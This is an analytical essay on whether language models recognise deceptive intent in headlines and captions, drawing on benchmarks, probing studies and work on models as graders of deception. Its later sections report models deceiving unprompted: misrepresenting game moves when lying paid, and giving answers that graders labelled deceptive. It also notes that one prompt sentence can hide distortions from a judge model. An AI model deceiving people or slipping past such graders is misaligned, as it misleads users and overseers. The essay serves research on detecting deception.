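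This could mean that the hint made GPT-4o worse at telling misleading items from faithful ones, or that it made the model require stronger evidence before flagging an item. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities. It can model each item as causing some amount of suspicion, with the judge flagging every item whose suspicion exceeds a threshold. Suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for misleading and faithful items, but the average is higher for misleading ones. Because the two curves overlap, a lower threshold catches more misleading items but also raises more false alarms.

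Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. Moving the threshold doesn't change it:

d′ = z(share of misleading items flagged) − z(share of faithful items flagged)

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve: 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent about 1 and 16 percent about −1. A judge who flags 84 percent of misleading items and 16 percent of faithful ones therefore has a d′ of about 2. A judge who flags the same share of each has a d′ of 0.

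Wu and colleagues don't report d′, but their percentages are enough to calculate it. Without a hint, GPT-4o flagged 71.1 percent of misleading items and 17.7 percent of faithful ones, so its d′ is 0.56 − (−0.93), or about 1.5.

| Hint given to GPT-4o | Misleading items flagged | Faithful items flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 18% | 1.5 |
| Sceptical | 88% | 39% | 1.4 |
| Trusting | 29% | 3% | 1.4 |

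GPT-4o's sensitivity hardly changed, so the hints mainly moved its threshold. The same calculation for nine other models gives a more mixed picture:

| Model | d′ without a hint | d′ with sceptical hint | d′ with trusting hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| o4-mini | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.7 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
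| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1.3 | 1.3 | no value (no false alarms) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The explanation fails for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, whose answers mostly repeated the hint. With the sceptical hint, it flagged 99.5 percent of misleading items and 96.6 percent of faithful ones. With the trusting hint, it flagged about 1 percent and 0.4 percent. Small size alone doesn't explain this, because GPT-4o-mini kept most of its ability to tell misleading items from faithful ones, even though the sceptical hint raised the share of misleading items it flagged from 30 to 85 percent.

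The two Gemini models are a different kind of exception, because their d′ rose with the trusting hint. With the hint, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged only 0.2 percent of faithful items but still caught 43 percent of misleading ones. The hint may have helped it dismiss false alarms. But at such extreme rates, d′ depends heavily on the exact shape of the curves, and a single pair of curves only roughly describes data that mix captions with pictures and subtle distortions with significant ones.

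The threshold at which a judge flags items also implies what share it expected to be misleading before reading them. A judge who considers wrongly flagging an honest item as bad as missing a misleading one should flag an item once it is more likely to be misleading than not. On that assumption, GPT-4o's answers match those of a judge who expects 43 percent of items to be misleading when given no hint, 65 percent after the sceptical hint and 15 percent after the trusting one.

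Those changes are reasonable for someone who believes the hint, because a source's reputation is evidence. Wu and colleagues still count the effect as a failure, since the prompt told the models to focus only on the content. They are right that the effect is dangerous in practice, because anyone who can add a sentence about reputable outlets to the prompt can hide more than half of the distortions that GPT-4o would otherwise catch.

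### Faithful captions are not honest mistakes

DeceptionDecoded has a more basic limitation as a test of intent, because every distortion in it is deliberate and every undistorted item is faithful to the article. A model could therefore get every answer right by checking for distortion, without considering the creator. Telling models to look for inconsistencies worked at least as well overall as telling them to consider what an item implied.

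The test items include no honest mistakes. A hurried editor who saw only the MH17 photograph might sincerely write that local people seemed indifferent. GPT-4o would probably flag that caption too, correctly judging it misleading but wrongly concluding that the editor meant to mislead. GPT-4o flagged subtle distortions about five times as often as faithful captions, so its flag is good evidence that something is wrong with a caption, but it is no evidence about intent when a deceiver and a mistaken editor would have written the same words.

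The human checks don't fill this gap. The students who confirmed the labels judged whether readers could be misled. In a separate check, they saw the creator's plan and judged whether the distortions fitted it, and they agreed that they did for 94 percent of the captions. Recognising that a caption fits a known plan is much easier than working out the plan from the caption.

Wu and colleagues also trained two small models on 6,000 of their items, which improved both models' scores on three other collections of misinformation. They take this as a sign that the models learned to reason about intent. On one collection, the average of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's F1 scores for fake and real items rose from 0.28 to 0.59. But a model that called everything real would score 0.23, because 70 percent of that collection is fake. Before training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had called every item in DeceptionDecoded honest, so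 much of its improvement may come from losing its truth bias. The training prompt was also about misinformation and did not mention intent.

In *MALicious INTent Dataset and Inoculating LLMs for Enhanced Disinformation Detection* (2026), five language models got better at detecting disinformation when they analysed a text's intent as part of their reasoning. The tests covered six collections and seven languages. However, a guess about intent can improve a verdict on the content even if the guess is wrong, as with the motives that OmiGraph infers.

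The newest model in either DEFABEL or DeceptionDecoded dates from April 2025, so neither study shows what the models of late 2026 can do. Stronger models may well catch more of the subtle captions and resist misleading hints. But if a deceiver and a mistaken editor are equally likely to write a given headline, the headline alone gives no evidence of which one wrote it. Even a stronger model would need other evidence, such as the writer's other headlines or which errors the outlet corrected.

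## What the errors show about whether models track communicative intent

What the errors show depends on what "tracking intent" means. A model that guesses a headline writer's motive wrong hasn't necessarily misunderstood anything if the headline gives no evidence of that motive. A right answer can be just as uninformative, because the model may reach it without considering the writer.

### Verdicts, evidence and representations

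In the least demanding sense, a model tracks communicative intent if it gives the right verdict. Every distortion in DeceptionDecoded is deliberate, so a program can do this just by flagging distorted items.

In a more demanding sense, tracking intent means using evidence about the writer. Suppose a model has judged the hot-tea headline and then sees a message from the editor admitting that she knows heat is the danger and hopes readers will blame tea. A model that uses this evidence should change its answer to "Was this deceptive?" but not to "Is this misleading?"

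In the most demanding sense, a model tracks intent if it has an internal representation of the writer's beliefs and aims, and that representation drives its verdict. Researchers look for one with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing a text. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. Researchers therefore also push the activations in the direction the probe found, which is called steering, and check whether the answer changes. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, argue that matching internal features to beliefs and intentions is too fragile by itself, and that researchers should tie it to tests of behaviour in varied settings.

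### Can a model learn about intent from text?

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on text can't learn to recover intent. They define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where people can use the expression e to evoke the communicative intent i, and understanding as recovering i from e. Listeners do this by combining the words with their knowledge of the situation and their guesses about the speaker's state of mind. A system that has only seen e has no examples of i to learn from.

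Bender and Koller's thought experiment has two English speakers stranded on separate islands, exchanging messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns which replies tend to follow which messages, and eventually impersonates one of them. It can manage small talk, and when the other islander describes a coconut catapult she has invented, it can reply "Cool idea, great job!" because that answer followed similar messages before. But when a bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help, since it has never connected the word "stick" with a stick. Bender and Koller put a similar question to GPT-2, an early language model, and its reply, "You're not going to get away with this!", was no help either.

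Today's chatbots can give sensible advice about bears, but this doesn't refute the argument, which covers only systems trained purely to predict text. Chatbots also learn from people's ratings of their answers and often from pictures. A better objection is that the octopus overheard only two people chatting, whereas real training data include confessions, trial reports and novels, in which people explain why they said what they said. Bender and Koller could answer that an explanation is just more text. That answer works well for coconuts but less well for motives, which nobody can see and which people also learn about partly from what others tell them.

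Andreas (2022) argues the opposite in *Language Models as Agent Models*. He claims that models, in learning to predict text, sometimes infer partial representations of an author's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations then influence their predictions. His simplest demonstration uses an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, a third believe another, and the rest believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article is a list of ten statements by a single author. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles without labelling their authors. A probe could then identify the type of author from the network's state at the fifth item with 98 percent accuracy. When he set the network's starting state to the average for the first type of author, 89 percent of the articles it produced were of that type.

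The 98 percent is probably about as high as any reader could score. If the two sets are the same size and share no statements, an author who believes everything will still draw the first five statements from a single set one time in 16. A reader can't tell those openings from a one-sided author's. Since a third of the authors believe everything, any reader would get about 2 percent of the answers wrong.

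So the network inferred as much about the author as the text allowed, but this helped it predict the text only because different authors went on to write different things. If a deceptive editor and a mistaken one put the same headline on the same article, telling them apart doesn't improve a model's predictions. The model could still learn about deception from texts that reveal the motive, such as an exposé of a newsroom.

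Andreas's example from real text has a similar limit. A network trained to predict 82 million Amazon reviews developed a single unit that indicated with 92 percent accuracy whether a review was favourable, and fixing that unit's value controlled the tone of the reviews the network wrote. But reviewers want readers to know what they think, so the result may not extend to deceivers, who hide their aim.

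### Implicature, irony and other people's beliefs

Models have become fairly good at inferring what speakers imply, though results vary with the material. *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) compared five models with people. GPT-4o's interpretations were close to the human ones for all three types of implicature, while smaller models did worse. *Understand the Implication* (2025) reports that models trained on explicit reasoning recovered implied meanings 11 percent better than models trained on labels alone.

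Models have more trouble with playful language. *You Really Didn't Get That?* (Hong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on indirect and joking comments from Chinese websites. The models averaged 68.7 percent, compared with 90.8 percent for people. They often recognized that a comment was ironic or playful but misidentified what its writer was using it to do. A model would make a similar mistake if it recognized that a headline was teasing but not whether the writer wanted to attract clicks, amuse readers or mislead them.

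GPT-4o also did worse than people on irony in *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025), until the prompt introduced a theory of how implied meaning works. Grice's theory generally helped more than relevance theory. Neither theory consistently affected its performance on deceit, possibly because both explain how listeners interpret a speaker who is trying to be understood, and a deceiver exploits that expectation.

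To judge whether an editor deceived anyone, a model also has to work out what the editor knew. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) tests a simple version of this skill. Models were told which painter a character could see at work and had to infer what colour the character believed something to be. Three models with about three billion parameters failed, and three with about seven billion succeeded. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 made no errors in 60 trials each. One of the small models scored 87 percent, but its accuracy differed by 28 points depending on whether the visible painter acted first or last, so it was partly repeating the latest colour.

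A model can succeed on such tasks using mechanisms that aren't specific to reasoning about minds. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, traced how a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model processes stories about false beliefs. Some of its components detect that a representation differs from the current state of the world, and others then retrieve the answer. They compared false beliefs with cases such as false photographs, which also misrepresent the world but involve no mind, and found that general mechanisms carried out much of the processing. They leave open whether the model also computes something specific to beliefs. A headline that departs from its article is a similar kind of mismatch, so a model might detect every distorted headline this way without representing what any editor believed.

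### When models know the speaker's motive

In the closest study to a direct test, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, gave models the same recommendation from different speakers. There were 16 speakers in each scenario, combining four degrees of closeness to the listener with four payments for making the recommendation. The team compared the models' answers with a mathematical account of a sensible listener, who assumes that speakers weigh two rewards:

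joint reward = λ × listener's reward + (1 − λ) × speaker's reward

Here λ measures the speaker's goodwill toward the listener. A speaker with λ = 1 cares only about the listener, so her recommendation is good evidence that the product is worth having. If λ = 0, a sensible listener learns little from her recommendation, because she would recommend anything that paid.

The team asked each model how much it trusted each speaker and how attractive it found each payment, then used the answers to predict how much the recommendation should influence its judgment. The correlation between these predictions and the model's judgments was 0.91 for GPT-4o, 0.85 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and only 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. GPT-4o's judgments also correlated with people's at 0.94. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were clearly using information about the speaker, because the recommendation itself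 didn't change.

The models did much worse with 300 real advertisements from YouTube videos than with the invented scenarios. Across three models and four ways of asking, the correlations ranged from −0.01 to 0.19. Adding a sentence that told the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives improved all 12 results, but the best was still only 0.31. Part of the drop may have occurred because every speaker was being paid to advertise. Their motives probably varied less than those in the invented scenarios, which would lower the correlations even if the models judged just as carefully. Still, the improvement after the reminder suggests that the models could take motives into account but often didn't unprompted.

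Models can also adjust to how a particular person speaks. In *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026), models followed instructions from one speaker who left things for the listener to infer and another who meant only what she said. All the models rated incomplete instructions lower when they came from the literal speaker, by 0.6 points for a GPT model, 0.28 for Gemini and 0.1 for Claude. The speaker rightly made no difference to the ratings when the instructions were complete.

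Information about a writer can also influence models when it shouldn't. In *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) used four models to produce 192,000 assessments of 4,800 statements. According to the University of Zurich, even a small cue such as the author's nationality could bias a verdict. A model that changes its verdict when told who wrote a text may therefore be reasoning about motives or applying a prejudice.

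### What probes find

Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, kept the final words of each message fixed and changed what came before them. For example, someone sharing a birdhouse says either that they are proud of it or that they want blunt criticism, then ends with "It works now". In six small open models, a probe on the activations at the end of the message correctly classified every sender as wanting recognition or criticism, even with phrasings that weren't in its training data. A classifier that used only word counts did no better than chance.

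The models didn't always act on that information. Three of the six often gave unrequested advice to people who wanted recognition, respecting their wishes only 57 to 65 percent of the time. Steering raised this to 85 to 98 percent, so a wrong response doesn't prove that a model failed to represent the sender's aim.

None of these senders was trying to hide anything, and most had practically announced what they wanted. When Kwon's messages only implied the aim, for instance by mentioning a birthday present or a portfolio, probes were still 87 to 95 percent accurate, but counting words now scored 65 percent. A probe trained on emotionally warm messages and tested on neutral ones scored between 63 and 83 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The models seem to represent the aim to some extent, and not just the warmth of the message.

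Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, tested how models rate bad motives. In their story, Dr Bauer discovers that one of his colleagues has been charging an insurer for work that nobody did. He reports the colleague in some versions and says nothing in others. Models then rate Bauer's motives. Wu and Shi also trained probes on Gemma 4 12B, an open model from Google, using 70 everyday events in versions that differed only in the sentence explaining why someone acted. They put the probes' readings and the model's ratings on the same scale, where 1 matches texts that state a motive and 0 matches texts that state its opposite.

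When Bauer reported his colleague within the clinic, the probe's reading for intent to harm was 0.10 and Gemma's rating was −0.02. When a sentence stated that he wanted to harm his colleague, the readings rose to between 0.90 and 1.01 and the ratings to between 0.52 and 1.02. Gemma represented little malice until the story stated it, so the low rating apparently didn't leave out a suspicion, at least not one that this probe could detect. Steering towards malice raised the ratings to the human level, so the representation does influence the answer. But the effect wasn't specific to malice, because steering also raised the ratings for self-interest and even for concern for others.

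People were more likely than Gemma to suspect the doctor. In a similar story about an insurance company, 8.5 to 16.3 percent of human answers mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass colleagues, compared with at most 1 percent of Gemma's answers. When a sentence about a grudge was added, Gemma's figure rose to between 55 and 93 percent. Four Claude models also rated the doctor charitably, though nobody outside Anthropic can examine their activations.

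If models judge editors' intentions similarly charitably, that would help explain why many of them label deceptive texts honest. But a whistleblower usually does something admirable, and models may judge someone less charitably when their headline contradicts the article. GPT-4o, for example, sometimes attributed intentional distortion to the creators of faithful items in DeceptionDecoded.

Models' representations of other people's beliefs can also be unstable. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which probes on two models with about seven billion parameters could distinguish a character's belief from the facts. Steering the models along the probes' directions changed their answers, but irrelevant changes to the prompt disturbed the representation of the character's belief more than that of the facts.

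### Five explanations for the errors

At least five things could explain why models misjudge headlines and the intent behind them. They aren't mutually exclusive.

| Explanation | What it predicts | A finding that fits | A finding that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| People dispute the labels | Errors cluster where annotators disagree | GPT-4 did well on headlines that all three annotators flagged and poorly on split ones | Models were near chance on DEFABEL's English arguments, where labels came from the writers' own beliefs |
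| The evidence is missing | Scores rise when models get relevant evidence | GPT-4o caught far more distorted captions when it had the article | It still missed many subtle distortions with the article available |
| The threshold has shifted | Correct flags and false alarms rise and fall together | Hints changed how much GPT-4o flagged but hardly changed its d′ | Qwen2.5-VL-32B's d′ fell sharply after a hint |
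| Models rely on surface cues | Verdicts follow tone when the claim stays the same | Models missed clickbait with a sober tone | Adding the article improves verdicts on the same caption |
| Models don't use intent at all | Evidence about the writer makes no difference | Mistral's explanations checked facts about camels and not what the authors believed | Models discount advice from people who are paid to give it |

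Disputed labels explain some errors on borderline items. In *Seeing Through Deception*, 32 of the 36 items on which the human checkers disagreed were subtle distortions, where the models also performed worst. The checkers mostly disagreed about whether a caption was misleading. Clearer labels on that question wouldn't provide evidence about the writer's motive.

Surface cues are hard to isolate because wording can change what a headline implies. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, wrote several headlines for each of 60 events and had four Chinese models rate how misleading they were on a five-point scale. A negative verb raised the ratings by 0.33 to 1.06 points compared with a neutral headline. Zhou and Zhang treat this as a weakness, but the same change raised ratings from 20 human participants by 0.76 points. A harsher verb can make a headline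 more misleading, so some of the shift may be correct. Supplying the article reduced the effect of framing on a separate rating, of how severe the event was, by 54 to 80 percent.

Missing evidence best explains the near-chance results on DEFABEL's English arguments, because nothing in the texts seemed to distinguish sincere writers from insincere ones. A shifted threshold can't explain these results.

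Models sometimes use intent. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet adjusted to the speaker's payment and goodwill, and Gemma adjusted to a stated motive. But when asked whether a headline is deceptive, a model may only check it against the article and treat any serious mismatch as deliberate. None of the headline studies can rule this out, because they don't vary the writer's motive while keeping the text the same.

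### The same headline with a different editor

A test could fix this by giving a model the same hot-tea headline and article each time and changing only a note about the editor. The model would answer two questions. Assuming that at least one reader ends up blaming tea, the right answers under the standard definition of deception would be as follows.

| What the model learns about the editor | Misleading? | Deceptive? |
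|---|---|---|
| She thought tea itself was the danger | Yes | No |
| She knew heat was the danger and wanted readers to blame tea | Yes | Yes |
| She knew heat was the danger, but cut words to save space and didn't foresee the confusion | Yes | No |
| She wrote the headline on a Tuesday afternoon | Yes | Impossible to tell |

The five explanations predict different results:

- If models lack only evidence, their answers about deception should become accurate once they have an informative note.
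- If they don't use intent at all, those answers should be the same for every note.
- If a note about bad motives merely lowers the threshold, models should also start calling more headlines misleading, including fair ones.
- If they rely on surface cues, their answers should change when someone rewords the headline or the note without changing what it conveys.
- If the labels are the problem, models should err mainly on notes that also divide people.

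The test also needs a fair headline, such as "Very hot drinks linked to increased risk of esophageal cancer". Suppose its editor wrongly believes the finding is false and wants to frighten people with it. Like Sartre's prisoner, she tries to deceive but leads people to the truth, so the headline is neither misleading nor deceptive. A model that judges the headline only by her motive would get this wrong.

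A model might also judge an editor's intent by the harm her headline does. People are more likely to call a side effect intentional if it is harmful, and *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) found the same bias in models after fine-tuning, the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. A model with this bias might call the careless editor deceptive because her headline frightened tea drinkers, even though she didn't foresee the confusion. Repeating the test with a headline whose false impression is harmless would show whether harm had affected the model's answer.

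Notes that state a motive may make the test too easy, since a model could match "wanted readers to blame tea" with "deceptive". The test would be harder if the notes gave only evidence and the model had to infer the motive. For example, the notes might say that the editor highlighted the paragraph about other hot drinks and then told a colleague that nobody clicks on "drinks".

Even if a model passed this version, that wouldn't show that an internal representation of the motive caused its verdict. When Wu and Shi added a sentence that made Bauer his colleague's rival for a job, Gemma's rating of Bauer's self-interest rose by 0.50 on their scale, but the probe's reading rose by only 0.03. So a model's answer can change while the representation the probe measures stays almost the same.

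A brief search of the preprint server arXiv in December 2026 found no study that ran this test on headlines, though a wider search might. The closest studies vary who makes a recommendation, what a sender wants before sending a fixed message, or why someone takes a fixed action. None includes separate questions about whether the same text is misleading and whether it is deceptive.

### Models as graders of deception

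Whether models track communicative intent matters beyond journalism because researchers use models to grade other models for deception, and a grader has to separate deception from error. Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, used GPT-5 Nano as the grader. It received each question, the tested model's written reasoning, its answer and the correct answer. Under the rubric, an answer counts as deceptive only if there is sufficient evidence of an attempt to mislead, and ordinary errors do not count. The grader agreed well with human annotators, with an F1 of 0.916 for deceptive answers.

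This grader has an advantage over someone judging a headline because the model's written reasoning can reveal its aim, much as the note about the editor does. The grader loses that advantage if the model leaves its aim out of its reasoning. A grader that ignored intent would then treat honest mistakes as deception, and one with a strong truth bias would miss real deception.

Asad and colleagues also asked the tested models how likely their own answers were to be true and how firmly they could defend them. Models tended to report low belief in their deceptive answers but greater readiness to defend them. Low reported belief identified deception well, scoring up to 0.99 when the team had told models to give false answers and up to 0.89 when it had not, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

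That method is suited to catching lies, but it could easily miss a headline that is true but misleading. An editor who wants readers to blame tea can sincerely report that her headline is true. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which separates honesty from accuracy, has a similar gap. It checks whether a model's statement contradicts what the model otherwise appears to believe, and a true but misleading statement can pass that check.

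Graders also face the question of whether a model has intentions at all. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) finds that models' deceptive behaviour changes with the role they are playing, the goals in the prompt and what the other party knows. However, a model playing a profit-maximising character kept concealing more information even when this worked against profit. The experiments didn't identify a deceptive aim of the model's own. A functional definition of deception avoids this problem, but graders who use one need another way to distinguish ordinary errors from deception, such as checking whether misleading people served the task the model was given.

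### From judging to writing

Developers want models to avoid misleading people and to notice when others do it. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks the company's models not to deceive people, including by creating false impressions with true statements or selective framing. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) asks for much the same, and treats deliberately withholding information that would change a user's understanding as a form of lying. To write a headline about hot tea without misleading readers, a model would have to predict that they will blame tea, which is the same inference it needs when judging someone else's headline.

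A model that can make that inference won't necessarily act on it. When Asad and colleagues showed models their own deceptive answers in a fresh conversation, the models still tended to rate them as unlikely to be true. A Qwen model that hadn't been told to lie gave answers that the grader labelled deceptive in 47 percent of the scenarios in one benchmark and 27 percent in another.

Better reasoning may even make deception more likely. In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (Taylor and Bergen, 2025), 18 models played simple games in which they chose a move and sent the other player a message about it. Nobody told them to lie, but every model misrepresented its move in at least some conditions, generally more often when lying benefited it. Models that did better on separate reasoning tests tended to misrepresent their moves more. This is only a correlation, and bluffing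 in a game is different from writing a misleading headline. But the results show that a model can understand how a message will affect its reader and use that understanding to mislead.

OMGuard, the small model trained to explain and judge misleading news previews, provides the best evidence that skill at judging headlines carries over to writing them. Working alone, it corrected far more misleading headlines than the same model without that training, apparently because it was better at detecting the problem. But it was told to correct the headlines, so this doesn't show that it would avoid misleading readers when writing its own.

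None of these studies tests that directly. Researchers could train one copy of a model to judge misleading headlines and another on an unrelated task, then have both write headlines for the same articles under instructions to attract clicks. The researchers would then need to ask readers what each headline led them to believe, because a grader with the writer's blind spots could miss the same false impressions.
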